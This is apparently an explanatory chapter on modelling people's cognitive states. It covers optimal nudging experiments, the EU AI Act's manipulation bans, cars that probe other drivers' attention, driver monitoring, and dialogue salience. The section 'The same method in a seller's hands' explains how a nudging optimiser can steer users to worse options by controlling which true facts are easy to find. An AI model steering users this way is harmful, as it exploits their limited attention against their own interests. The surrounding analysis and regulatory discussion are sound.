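The first reward applies to every look and the second to stopping. When the person stops, the policy $\pi$ picks the option that seems best under the belief $b$, breaking ties at random, and the person receives that option's true expected value, $U(a)$. The phone's owner chose between rooms, but here the person also chooses whether to find out more first, and the model applies computational rationality to that choice as well.

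Suppose option A pays 75 points for certain. Option B has two equally likely outcomes, one of which pays 75. The person hasn't seen the other payoff but knows that such payoffs average 75, with a standard deviation of 36. Both options have an expected value of 75, so choosing now earns 75 on average. A look at the hidden payoff would move B's value up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 36 = 18 points. If it moves up the person takes B, and if it moves down the person takes A and loses nothing. For a normal distribution, the average gain is

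$$\frac{0.5 \times 36}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 7.2$$

The person should therefore look if doing so costs less than 7.2 points. If the hidden payoff counted with a probability of only 0.1, looking would be worth about 1.4 points, so a cost of 2 points would deter the person but a cost of 1 would not. Looking is also worth less when one option already looks much better. If A were worth 93 for certain, looking at the payoff with a probability of 0.5 would be worth only 1.5 points, because B would rarely turn out to be better.

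With many hidden payoffs, finding the best order to look at them in takes a lot of computation. Callaway and colleagues therefore assume that people are "meta-greedy", judging each look as if they had to choose immediately after it. People who follow this rule can stop too early. Suppose B is 22 points behind and has two hidden payoffs, each with a probability of 0.5, and the model subtracts 1 point for each look. One look is worth 0.96 points, less than the 1 point subtracted, so a greedy person stops, although looking at both would be worth 2.7 points, more than the 2 subtracted. Callaway and colleagues cite earlier research in which the greedy rule explained people's clicks nearly as well as the optimal one.

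### Where to spend the budget

A nudge in this model reduces the cost of some looks. The designer can't raise any cost or reduce one below zero, and the total reduction has to stay within a budget. Without a budget, the designer would reduce every cost to zero.

The designer also knows the hidden payoffs and uses them to decide which costs to cut. In the example with a probability of 0.1, suppose the designer cuts the cost of looking from 2 points to 1. If the hidden payoff is 147, B is really worth 82.2 points. A person who doesn't look picks at random and gets 78.6 on average, while a person who looks takes B and gets 81.2 after subtracting the cost of looking. If the hidden payoff is 75, a person who looks loses a point and gains nothing. A designer who can see the payoff will therefore cut the cost only when the payoff is surprising. If the designer can't see it, the same cut gains the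 person 0.4 points on average.

Nudges chosen without knowing the answers could do little for someone who already searches perfectly. Taking six points off the charge for looking up facts could never gain such a person more than six points, because they could already have done the same search for at most six points more. Most of the benefit of optimal nudging may therefore come from knowing the answers. But an assistant that knew all the answers could just recommend an option, as the maze assistant could just tell the user which way to turn. Helping the user look up facts makes more sense when the assistant knows the facts but not how much the user cares about each one. For example, it can display the cancellation fee without knowing whether the user expects to cancel.

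### The 2020 experiment

Callaway and colleagues recruited 150 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to test the method, and excluded any who failed an attention check. In each problem, participants chose one of six options. A simulated lottery then drew one of 100 balls in three colours, and each option's payoff depended on the colour drawn. Participants could see the number of balls of each colour, but some payoffs were hidden. Revealing a hidden payoff took up to four clicks, and each click deducted one point.

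Each problem had a budget of six points for reducing the cost of revealing payoffs. Revealing the whole table cost 36 points on average. In half the problems the model placed the cuts, and in the other half the computer picked three payoffs at random and took two points off the cost of revealing each. Each participant faced both kinds of problem. Costs already varied from payoff to payoff, so participants couldn't tell which ones had been cut.

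| Average points per problem | Random cuts | Cuts placed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Payout from the chosen option | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Spent on clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Net earnings | 81.55 | 89.66 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Nearly all of the 8.1-point gain came from better choices, and only half a point came from spending less on clicks. Choosing at random would have paid about 76 points, so the model's cuts more than doubled what participants gained by searching. The sums were tiny, since ten points were worth one cent.

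The model has an advantage in this comparison because random cuts are made without using the hidden payoffs. The result shows that cuts work better when the designer can see the payoffs. Measuring how much the theory of search contributes would require comparing the model with another method that also uses the payoffs.

### Defaults, suggestions and free information

*Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023), the fuller paper by the same three researchers, includes such a rival and also applies the theory to familiar nudges. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) describes the 2023 paper's four experiments. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) re-estimates the human results from the original data to compare people with language models.

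Participants chose between baskets of prizes. They knew how many points each type of prize was worth, but had to pay to reveal how many of each type a basket contained. The point values always added up to 30 and the counts ranged from 0 to 10, so a basket picked at random was worth about 150 points.

| Nudge | Scored games per person | What people did | Average net points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A default basket | 32 | Chose it 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it had no label | 161 without, 175 with |
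| A randomly suggested basket | 30 | Chose it 35% of the time when suggested early, 25% when suggested late | 171 without, 171 early, 174 late |
| One type of prize cheaper to reveal | 28 | Looked there first 94% of the time if it was the most valuable prize, 57% otherwise | 168 without, 175 with |
| Six counts revealed for free | 30 | | 163 random, 170 extreme, 175 chosen by the model |

The default was the basket with the most prizes, whatever they were worth. People who accepted it got a fairly good basket without paying to look. This default suits people who value all the prizes about equally, but it can be a poor choice for others. Suppose the five prizes are worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. A basket containing 9, 8, 4, 2 and 9 of them has 32 prizes and is worth 108 points. One containing 3, 4, 5, 8 and 3 has only 23 prizes but is worth 194 points. An assistant that uses average preferences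 to set everyone's defaults would make the same mistake with unusual users.

A suggestion came with one free fact, the largest count in the suggested basket. People followed the suggestions more often than the 17 per cent expected from picking among six baskets at random, as they should after seeing something good about a basket. They were less likely to follow a suggestion that came late, after they had already found a basket they liked. Because the suggested basket was random, the suggestions did little to raise their earnings.

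In the third experiment, revealing one type of prize cost one point instead of three. The seven-point gain may have little to do with better choices, because someone who made the same three or four looks at the lower cost would save six to eight points. Starting with the prize that is cheaper to reveal may not be a mistake either, even when another prize is worth more. If the cheaper one to reveal is worth 13 points and the best one 16, looking at the cheaper one provides nearly as much information for one point instead of three.

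The fourth experiment is the best test of the theory. In every condition, the computer picked three of the six free counts at random. Depending on the condition, it picked the other three at random, by taking the most extreme counts in the table, or with the model. Taking the most extreme counts also uses the whole table, but it doesn't model how people search. People earned seven points more with it than with random picks, and another five with the model. Modelling the search helped, but showing the most extreme counts was enough to get more than half of the improvement.

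### From clicks to thoughts

The theory is easy to apply in these experiments because the task makes deliberation visible. People click each time they want to look at a number, the experimenter sets the cost of each click, and the revealed numbers show what the person has learned. With a real phone contract, the designer would have to guess all of this. Someone may read a line without taking it in, or recall last year's contract without looking at anything.

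The guesses are hard to check against behaviour. In the example of options A and B, the person looks when $p\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is greater than the cost of looking, where $p$ is the probability that the payoff counts and $\sigma$ is how much the person expects it to vary. Doubling both $\sigma$ and the cost leaves the person's decisions unchanged. A user who doesn't look up the cancellation fee may find the terms tiring to read, or may be confident that all such fees are small. A shorter page would help with the first problem, but for the second the assistant would have to tell the user that this fee is unusually high.

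Even in the laboratory, a look may cost a person more than the price on the screen, because looking also takes effort. If that effort is worth half a point to the person, cutting the price from 2 points to 1 leaves a total cost of 1.5, so a look worth 1.4 points is still not worthwhile. The extra cost is a cognitive bound, and it probably varies from person to person. Felso estimated such costs from people's clicks in a planning task, including a cost for looking further into the future, and found that a model with these personal costs explained their planning better than simpler models did. The experiments on optimal nudging assumed the same costs for everyone, but an assistant could use such estimates to choose which prices to cut for each user.

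*Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall* (Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) extends the same approach to thinking that involves no clicks, by modelling how long people keep trying to remember something. In the model, a person should keep trying as long as the chance of success times its value exceeds the expected cost of trying, just as the owner of the lost phone should retrace the evening only if that saves more time than it takes. As the model predicts, people searched longer for memories that felt stronger, but the numerical fit was only moderate. To make the problem solvable, the researchers assumed that people can directly observe their progress towards recalling something. They call this a simplification, not a claim about how memory works. In the second experiment, people pressed a key to see each cue, which made their attention partly visible again.

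The 2020 paper suggests that a much simplified model of someone's thinking may be enough to produce helpful nudges, even if they aren't the best ones. The success of the extreme rule makes that plausible. But the paper leaves out what people infer from the nudge itself. People who notice that an assistant keeps highlighting one fact will wonder why, and may take the highlight as advice or as a sales tactic. The model predicts neither reaction because it assumes that people learn only from the fact, not from how easy it is to find.

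### Nudging or teaching

Nudges work immediately and require nothing from the user, which suits decisions that people make once, such as choosing a pension. They can also free up attention for other decisions. In one laboratory experiment with two simultaneous tasks, simplifying one task or giving it a good default also improved people's choices in the other. Outside the laboratory, nudges have smaller effects than the famous examples suggest. In trials by two large US nudge units, nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic publications.

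A nudge helps only with decisions that somebody has arranged. An alternative is to teach people to search better, which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) call boosting. They describe nudges as targeting behaviour and boosts as targeting competence. A boost should keep working after the assistant is gone. In the example of options A and B, a useful lesson would be to look first at payoffs with a high probability, because the value of looking up a payoff rises in proportion to its probability.

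The metalevel model can also produce such lessons. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes how a computer can solve the model to find the strategy that best balances decision quality against planning effort. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) converts strategies into logical formulas that people can read as rules. A tutor can then let people practise and give them feedback on how they plan, not only on how their decisions turn out. In experiments with one such tutor, people who received feedback improved their planning strategies significantly more than people who practised without it, and the benefit carried over to harder planning problems.

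That is good evidence that people can learn to plan better from a tutor, but harder laboratory problems are still very different from phone contracts. Practice also takes time. In the 2020 experiment, the nudges were worth about 0.8 cents per problem, so even ten minutes of training to achieve the same gain would be worthwhile only over a great many decisions. Teaching makes most sense for skills people use constantly, or when they will face choices arranged by someone they can't trust.

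A third possibility is to let people set their own nudges. Reijula and Hertwig (2020) call this self-nudging in *The citizen choice architect* and propose it as a tool for self-control. An assistant could ask its user which facts to put first when comparing contracts, then use that order every time. The user would know about the nudge and could change it, but users who don't know that cancellation fees matter would not think to ask for them.

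Nudges probably matter most to the people who find a decision hardest. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities* (2021) combined field data with preregistered studies and found that nudges had a larger effect on people with less knowledge of the subject, weaker numerical skills or lower socioeconomic status. Good nudges therefore narrowed the gap between these people and others, while nudges towards inferior options widened it.

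### The same method in a seller's hands

The optimiser maximises whatever quantity the designer chooses. In the 2020 experiment, this was the user's payout minus the cost of clicking. Callaway and colleagues also give formulas for two other goals, the quality of the choice alone and the probability that the person picks a particular option. They intend the last one for public goals such as recycling, but a seller could use it just as easily.

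Suppose again that option A pays 75 points for certain. Option B pays a known 75 with a probability of 0.8, and has two hidden payoffs, 111 and 3, with a probability of 0.1 each. B is therefore worth 71.4 points on average, so A is the better choice. Looking up either hidden payoff costs 2 points, which is more than it seems to be worth, and the designer can make one of the two lookups 1 point cheaper.

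| Which look becomes cheaper | What the person sees | What B then seems to be worth | Choice | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | 75 | A or B at random | 73.2 on average |
| The one at the bad payoff | 3 | 67.8 | A | 74.0 |
| The one at the good payoff | 111 | 78.6 | B | 70.4 |

Whichever payoff is made easier to look up, the person checks it and stops, because the remaining look is not worth 2 points. With the same budget, a helpful designer ensures that the person chooses A, and a seller ensures that they choose B. The seller does this without lying or removing options, and even makes some information easier to find. The seller's nudge leaves the person worse off than no nudge because they treat the fact as if it had become easier to look up by chance.

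A better user model makes this kind of steering more effective, because the seller, like a helpful assistant, needs to know when the user will stop looking. Teaching users to ask why one fact is so prominent offers some protection, since they may then check further. But a company that profits from steering its users has little reason to teach them this.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

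Two of the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, concern manipulation. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Both bans apply whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect.

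The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5, effective 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online guide to the Act, this brings the list to ten and nothing already in force was rolled back, so both bans on manipulation still stand. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also applies to providers outside the EU if they place AI systems on the EU market.

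The seller in the example would probably not fall under either ban. Losing three points is not significant harm, and even if the options were loans, the seller could argue that showing a true fact more prominently does not impair anyone's ability to decide. Under the Act's recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are also not in themselves harmful manipulation. A regulator would have a stronger case against a system that worked out where each borrower would stop looking and put the ruinous terms after that point.

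The second ban would cover poor memory caused by dementia, as a disability. It does not list ordinary forgetfulness or a habit of not reading past the second line, although an assistant that models the user's memory and attention could estimate either one and a seller could exploit it.

Optimal nudging makes enforcement easier because the designer must write down the goal. Callaway and colleagues argue that this makes nudges more transparent and would let users choose the goal themselves. An auditor with access to the code could check whether it maximises the user's payout or the sales of option B. This check would be much harder for an assistant that had learned what to highlight from sales figures, because its code might not contain a formula for the user's choice.

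## Testing whether a driver is paying attention

The assistant in the maze learned about its user only by watching, so it had to wait for the user to do something informative. People often provoke a response instead. A driver who wants to change lanes but can't tell whether the driver alongside is paying attention may edge over slightly to see whether the other car slows down. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) showed how an automated car could plan such tests. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes that work as pioneering and uses a similar method for robots moving through crowds.

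### Two models of the other driver

The automated car can observe the physical state $x$, which consists of the position, heading and speed of both vehicles, but not $\phi$, which is whether the other driver is attentive or distracted. The model assumes $\phi$ is fixed for the whole encounter, although attention can change in a second.

Each value of $\phi$ has its own model of how the driver behaves. Sadigh and colleagues used recordings of people driving in a simulator to estimate how much weight drivers put on speed, lane-keeping and avoiding collisions. Their method was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour. They then adjusted the estimated weights to model two drivers, giving the distracted one a lower weight for avoiding collisions.

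This convenient shortcut describes someone who knows about the other car and doesn't much mind hitting it. In the model, both drivers even know the automated car's next moves in advance. A person looking at a phone cares about collisions as much as anyone, but doesn't know that one is coming. The two descriptions make similar predictions while the driver's eyes are down, but they differ once the driver looks up, because a real driver would then brake hard. They also call for different help, since sounding the horn would alert the real driver but wouldn't tell the modelled one anything new.

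The car assumes that drivers choose their actions by a rule much like softmax choice. When it takes an action $u_R$ and the driver responds with $u_H$, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\phi) \propto b_t(\phi)\, P(u_H \mid x_t, u_R, \phi)$$

The car's own action appears in this formula, so by choosing $u_R$ well, the car can make the two kinds of driver respond differently.

### What one response reveals

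Suppose the car thinks the other driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and moves slightly towards the driver's lane. With invented figures, attentive drivers brake in response 80 per cent of the time and distracted drivers 20 per cent. If the driver brakes, then

$$P(\text{attentive} \mid \text{brakes}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

If the car stays in its lane and watches, attentive drivers might brake 50 per cent of the time for ordinary reasons, and distracted drivers 45 per cent. Seeing the driver brake once then raises the estimated probability that the driver is attentive to only 0.53. The car would need to see the driver brake about 13 times in a row for it to reach 0.8.

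Sadigh and colleagues measure the value of a response by how much it reduces the entropy of the car's belief. At each step the car's reward is

$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy, $r_{\text{goal}}$ rewards progress and avoiding collisions, and λ sets how much these count against information. The car plans several moves ahead, carries out the first, and plans again. The table gives the average reduction in entropy for the two options, in bits.

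| | Belief if the driver brakes | Belief if not | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small move towards the lane | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.278 |
| Ordinary driving | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.002 |

The small move provides about 150 times as much information. If it costs two points of progress and λ is 0.1, the cost counts as 0.2 and the test is worthwhile. After one response, the car's belief that the driver is attentive is either 0.8 or 0.2. A second test would provide only 0.18 bits on average, which is less than the cost, so the car should stop testing.

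That stopping point has little to do with how much information the car needs to choose an action. If pulling out is safe only when the probability that the driver is attentive is at least 95 per cent, the car needs three braking responses in a row, but under this objective it stops testing after one. If the car has no reason to change lanes, the result is useless, but the objective still rewards testing. In the model of attention as a cost, by contrast, people looked up a fact only if it might change their choice. Solving the full POMDP would also give information value only if it might change the car's choice, but Sadigh and colleagues considered the full POMDP too slow to solve. They chose λ by experiment, and don't claim that their method solves the full POMDP.

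### Simulations and eight real drivers

Sadigh and colleagues tried the method in three situations. In two of them, both on a highway, the car nudged into the other driver's lane or braked slightly in front of them. In the third, it inched forward at an intersection. They compared this car with a passive one that updated its beliefs in the same way but planned only to avoid collisions.

In simulation, the active car estimated the driver's attentiveness more accurately than the passive car in every situation. The passive car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and vice versa. The simulated drivers followed the same two models that the car used to interpret them, so this result, like the one from the maze, shows that the method works when its assumptions about people are correct.

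The user study tested those assumptions on eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person encountered both the active and the passive car twice, once while paying attention to the road and once while playing a game on a phone. The order of the four conditions varied from person to person.

Averaged over both cars, the probability assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active car did significantly better than the passive one with both kinds of driver (p < .0001). Sadigh and colleagues show the size of this advantage only as curves over time and don't report how often either car would have classified a driver correctly. Their F statistics of 3,080 and 1,445 are very large for a study of eight people, probably because the analysis treated successive moments of the same drive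 as independent observations.

The drivers' behaviour is more convincing than the statistics. When the car nudged in or braked, attentive drivers tended to keep a larger distance than distracted ones. When it inched into the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and let it through. With the passive car, the two groups drove much more alike. But the distracted drivers were playing a phone game, which is an extreme distraction, and the study does not show whether a small nudge would reveal a driver who was watching the road but thinking about work.

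A later paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), looked at whether the information was useful and reported that active testing also made the car more efficient. It extended the method to drivers' intentions.

### The cost of being tested

The test is most dangerous when the driver is distracted. In the example, a distracted driver fails to brake 80 per cent of the time, so the car must be able to withdraw safely even if nobody reacts. In the user study, the car returned to its lane when the driver seemed distracted, and at the intersection it backed up. The need to withdraw limits how far the car can move, and a smaller movement probably produces a smaller difference between how attentive and distracted drivers react.

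A reassuring result is risky too. At a belief of 0.8 that the driver is attentive, one in five of the drivers who braked is distracted and may have braked for some other reason. The result also goes out of date. If attentive and distracted drivers each have a 10 per cent chance of switching every second, a belief of 0.8 should fall to about 0.6 within five seconds, but the model keeps it at 0.8 because it treats attention as fixed. The test itself may also change the driver's attention, since a distracted driver may look up from a phone when a car drifts towards them, and may not stay attentive for long.

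Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, and they warn that a defensive driver might become more aggressive. The other driver has also not agreed to take part. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) raises the related question of what happens if people know that the robot is learning. Suppose drivers discover that automated cars edge over and then retreat, and attentive drivers start braking only 40 per cent of the time. If the car starts with a belief of 0.5 that a driver is attentive, braking should then raise it to 0.67 instead of 0.8, and a failure to brake should lower it to 0.43. A car that still used the old figures would lower it to 0.2, and would mistake many attentive drivers who chose not to brake for distracted ones.

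Ji and colleagues reduced their robot's aggressiveness to keep people comfortable. In simulation, their active method cut the error in estimating people's personalities by 29 per cent and the robot's uncertainty by 80 per cent, compared with passive observation. If the passive estimates were roughly calibrated, the active robot gained more confidence than its accuracy justified. In a car, such overconfidence could cause a collision.

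### Planners that know when to stop

Recent research has focused on making tests shorter and safer. In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) penalise the car for being uncertain about the other driver, which encourages it to test them, and require a larger safety margin the more uncertain it is. Both the penalty and the extra margin shrink as the car learns. If the variance of its estimate falls from 1 to 0.25, the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the extra margin shrinks by three quarters.

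This car succeeded in 94.6 per cent of 500 simulated lane merges and crashed in 1.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues' version of the 2018 method succeeded in 86.6 per cent and crashed in 3.0 per cent. But another planner that learns about drivers as it goes crashed only seven times, compared with six for the new method. In these simulations, the tests mainly saved time. When Wang and colleagues removed parts of their own method in separate runs, the version that crashed least kept a fixed safety margin and did not seek information. It crashed in 0.5 per cent of merges, compared with 0.9 per cent for the full method, but took 7.9 seconds on average instead of 5.6.

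Most of these planners no longer estimate attention. The hidden trait in Wang and colleagues' simulations ranges from cooperative to aggressive. In *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car on a ramp speeds up to test whether the other driver is cautious enough to yield. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) classifies drivers as aggressive, neutral or cooperative. Willingness to yield is more directly relevant to merging than attention is. However, a distracted driver and an aggressive one may both fail to yield, and a planner that puts them in the same category can't predict when a horn would help.

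Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, object that a robot that focuses too narrowly on gathering information takes many wrong actions. Their robots also weigh progress on the task, and steer people towards situations where different goals would lead to different next moves. A wrong guess in a shared kitchen wastes an ingredient. Testing drivers is riskier, because the situations that best distinguish attentive drivers from distracted ones often require somebody to brake.

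### Watching the car's own driver

An automated car can point a camera at its own driver's eyes, though it usually can't see the eyes of a driver in the next lane. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes how the car could warn a driver who had not seen a pedestrian, and give no warning if the driver was already watching.

Cameras are good at detecting visible behaviour. *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection* reports a test with 27 people in which the system caught every glance to the left, right, up or down. It recognised only 20 of the 27 when they were sitting normally and facing forward, and false warnings would soon annoy the other seven.

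To know whether the driver has looked at a particular pedestrian, the car must also work out where on the road the driver's gaze falls. Head position helps, because the same view of the eyes can correspond to different gaze directions when the head turns. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) found that adding head position consistently improved estimates of gaze direction. Sharma and Chakraborty (2026), in *SGAP-Gaze*, combined images of the driver's face with images of the road, using data from 35 professional drivers in the Indian city of Kanpur. The estimated gaze point was off by 96 pixels on average, or 6.6 per cent of the image's diagonal. In busy traffic, that is enough to confuse a pedestrian with the car next to them. The system was still more accurate than earlier ones, including in the outer parts of the scene,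 where drivers seldom look but a pedestrian may step out.

### Drivers the system has never seen

Mental states are harder to recognise than glances, particularly in a new driver. For *MultiMental-IAS*, Gül, Singh and Naik (2026) recorded 23 people in a driving simulator in six states: normal, distracted, alerted, stressed, relaxed and drowsy. They trained models on the car's movements, brain and pulse signals from a headband, and low-resolution video of the cabin. The table gives macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and counts all six states equally. Guessing would score about 0.17.

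| Input | Drivers seen in training | New drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Car's movements | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Brain and pulse signals | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Cabin video | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| All three, with each signal's average level removed from the brain and pulse data | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The scores in the first column are high partly because a model could recognise which recording the data came from. Gül and colleagues recorded each state in separate blocks of up to five minutes, then trained on the first part of each block and tested on the last. A model could therefore learn to link a driver's "stressed" block with a certain pulse-signal level, which depends on how the headband sits. That link doesn't carry over to other people, and the accuracy of brain and pulse signals fell almost to chance with new drivers. The car's movements were the least accurate single input for familiar drivers and the most accurate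 for new ones.

For new drivers, the combined model detected half of the distracted periods, and 54 per cent of its "distracted" labels were correct. Distracted periods made up about a sixth of the data. If a driver were distracted only 5 per cent of the time and the model made errors at the same rates, fewer than one in four of those labels would be correct. The participants were also asked to act distracted by glancing away and using an infotainment system, which is probably easier to detect than a wandering mind.

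Zhang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *EyeCue*, tried to detect mind-wandering from eye movements and video of the road. Their system labelled 74 per cent of short clips correctly, where guessing would get half right. When they tested it on a whole dataset they had left out of training, accuracy fell to between 60 and 68 per cent. Accuracy was 54 per cent with gaze alone, because staring at one spot can be sensible at a red light but worrying on an open road. The correct answers came from annotators who judged each clip by how the driver's gaze fitted the scene, so these figures measure how well the system agreed with the annotators, from much the same evidence, rather than how well it detected mind-wandering.

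In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025) had 29 people drive in a simulator with and without sums to do, so they knew when the drivers were distracted. The drivers looked at the centre of the road 73.3 per cent of the time with sums and 76.1 per cent without. The standard deviation was about 13 percentage points in each case. Turning on adaptive cruise control made a bigger difference than the sums did. If the figures follow a normal distribution, a reading of 73.3 per cent would raise the probability that a driver is distracted from 0.5 to only 0.506. Knowing the driver's usual figure would help, since much of the variation is between people.

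Drivers' gaze was more concentrated while they were working out a sum than in the drives without sums, but it tended to wander more between sums. A system that averages gaze over several minutes will partly cancel out these two effects, and one that looks for a fixed stare will miss the periods between sums.

### Looking without noticing

Even a perfect eye tracker could not show for certain what a driver had noticed, because gaze shows only where the eyes point, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) says that workload and reduced readiness may also have no distinctive outward sign.

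Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, tested drivers on real roads. Thirteen drivers made 91 left turns at complex urban intersections. A minute after each turn, they tried to pick out the road users they had met from a set of pictures. They had looked directly at 73 per cent of the relevant road users but recognised only 36 per cent. Their gaze did not predict which ones they would recognise. They also recognised 18 per cent of the road users that had never come within 10 degrees of their gaze, perhaps through peripheral vision or lucky guesses.

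A driver can notice a cyclist and forget them within a minute, so the low recognition rate doesn't prove that the drivers had failed to notice. But forgetting can also cause a crash. In the simulator experiments of *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, drivers pulling out at junctions failed to report between 13 and 18 per cent of approaching motorcycles. Their eye movements were similar whether or not they reported the motorcycle. When they failed to report one, they had made more head movements and waited longer after first looking at it, which suggests that some had seen the motorcycle and forgotten it while checking the other direction. *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss* describes a related failure, in which even drivers with normal sight missed changes that happened while they were looking towards the other side of an intersection.

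A car that cancelled its warning as soon as the driver looked at a motorcycle would therefore fail to warn the driver in many of the cases where a warning was needed. The car should instead treat a look as evidence that loses value over the following seconds, and still give the warning if the driver starts to pull out.

A driver's response is better evidence of attention than where they are looking, which is a reason to reconsider active tests. Researchers already measure attention with detection response tasks, in which a driver reacts to an unexpected signal such as a light or a buzz. Zhang and colleagues object that such tasks can disrupt normal driving. A car could limit the disruption by testing its driver only when gaze and steering don't clearly show whether the driver is paying attention. This kind of test also doesn't involve moving towards another car.

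## What the listener still has in mind: conversation and chat assistants

A listener can forget something they were told, just as a driver can see a motorcycle and forget it before pulling out, so a speaker has to judge whether to say it again. Early programs for planning dialogue mostly left out anything the listener already knew or could work out. In 1996 Marilyn Walker, in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, counted how often people say such things anyway. In 55 calls to a radio programme about personal finance, about 12 per cent of the utterances repeated, or followed from, something already said. Some confirmed that a caller had heard the answer, and others brought a fact back to mind just before it was needed. After a digression of 14 utterances about retirement, one adviser reminded a caller that her certificates all ran for six months, then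 used this fact to argue that she should spread her money around.

Two years earlier, Walker and Rambow had described a shorter example in *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions*. A group was choosing an Indian restaurant for lunch, and someone said, "Listen to Ramesh. He's Indian." Everyone present already knew he was Indian. In their account, a listener can know a fact without having it in mind, and only facts in mind, which they call salient, can influence a decision.

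### A memory with a moving pointer

To test this explanation, Walker and Rambow modelled what a listener has in mind by adapting a memory model that the psychologist Thomas Landauer published in 1975. In this model, memory is a cube of 16 × 16 × 16 positions, with edges that wrap around. The agent stores each new fact at the position marked by a pointer, which then moves a short distance in a random direction. To remember something, the agent searches outwards from the pointer, up to a maximum number of steps called the search radius. Facts beyond the radius are still stored, but the agent can't use them. The radius is therefore the cognitive bound, and the facts within it are part of the cognitive state.

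A radius of 1 covers seven of the 4,096 positions, a radius of 3 covers 63, and a radius of 7 covers 575. Recent facts are the easiest to reach because the pointer is still close to them. If it moves one step at a time, a fact from 20 steps ago is within reach about one time in nine with a radius of 3, and about two times in three with a radius of 7. Repeating a fact stores another copy near the pointer, so facts that come up often are also easier to find.

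A fact in this memory goes out of reach only when new facts move the pointer away from it, not because time passes. This puts the model closer to the interference account of forgetting than to the decay account. Every reminder therefore has a drawback, because storing it moves the pointer further from something else.

### When repetition helps

Walker gave this memory to pairs of simulated agents that had to agree on furniture for a two-room house. Each agent has 12 items, worth between 10 and 56 points, and both agents are given all the values at the start. They take turns proposing items, and each can accept the other's proposal or suggest something better. The plan has space for four items in each room, and its score is their total value. An agent can only compare options within its search radius, so one with a small radius may accept a poor item because it finds no alternative.

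Some agents simply propose an item. Others first restate a reason that their partner already knows, such as "Putting in the green rug is worth 56." Performance is the value of the plan minus the effort of both agents:

$$\text{performance} = \text{plan value} - (c_m \times \text{messages} + c_i \times \text{inferences} + c_r \times \text{retrievals})$$

Here $c_m$, $c_i$ and $c_r$ are the points deducted for each message, inference and retrieval from memory. All three are zero unless the table lists another value. Walker simulated 200 dialogues for each strategy and range of radius, and the table compares agents that restated something with agents that didn't. Even 0.01 points per retrieval adds up, because every position searched counts as a retrieval.

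| Task | What the agents restate | Radius 3–4 | Radius 6–7 | Radius 11–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on furniture | The item's value | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| The same, with 0.01 points per retrieval and 1 point per message and per inference | The item's value | No difference | Better | No clear difference |
| The same, with 10 points per message | The item's value | Worse | No difference | Worse |
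| Both must also know each item's value | The item's value | Better | Better | Better |
| The same, with 10 points per message | The item's value | Better | Better | Worse |
| Match colours within a room | An earlier agreement | Better | No difference | No difference |
| Match colours across rooms | An earlier agreement | Better | Better | Better |
| Agree on furniture | That an item is used up | Worse | No difference | Better |
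| The same, but one mistake ruins the plan | That an item is used up | No difference | Better | Better |

Restating values was most useful when both agents had to know why they had chosen each item. Many real plans don't require this. In Walker's example, a union and a company can agree on a shorter working week for different reasons. But if circumstances change, people who agreed for the same reason are more likely to change their plans in compatible ways.

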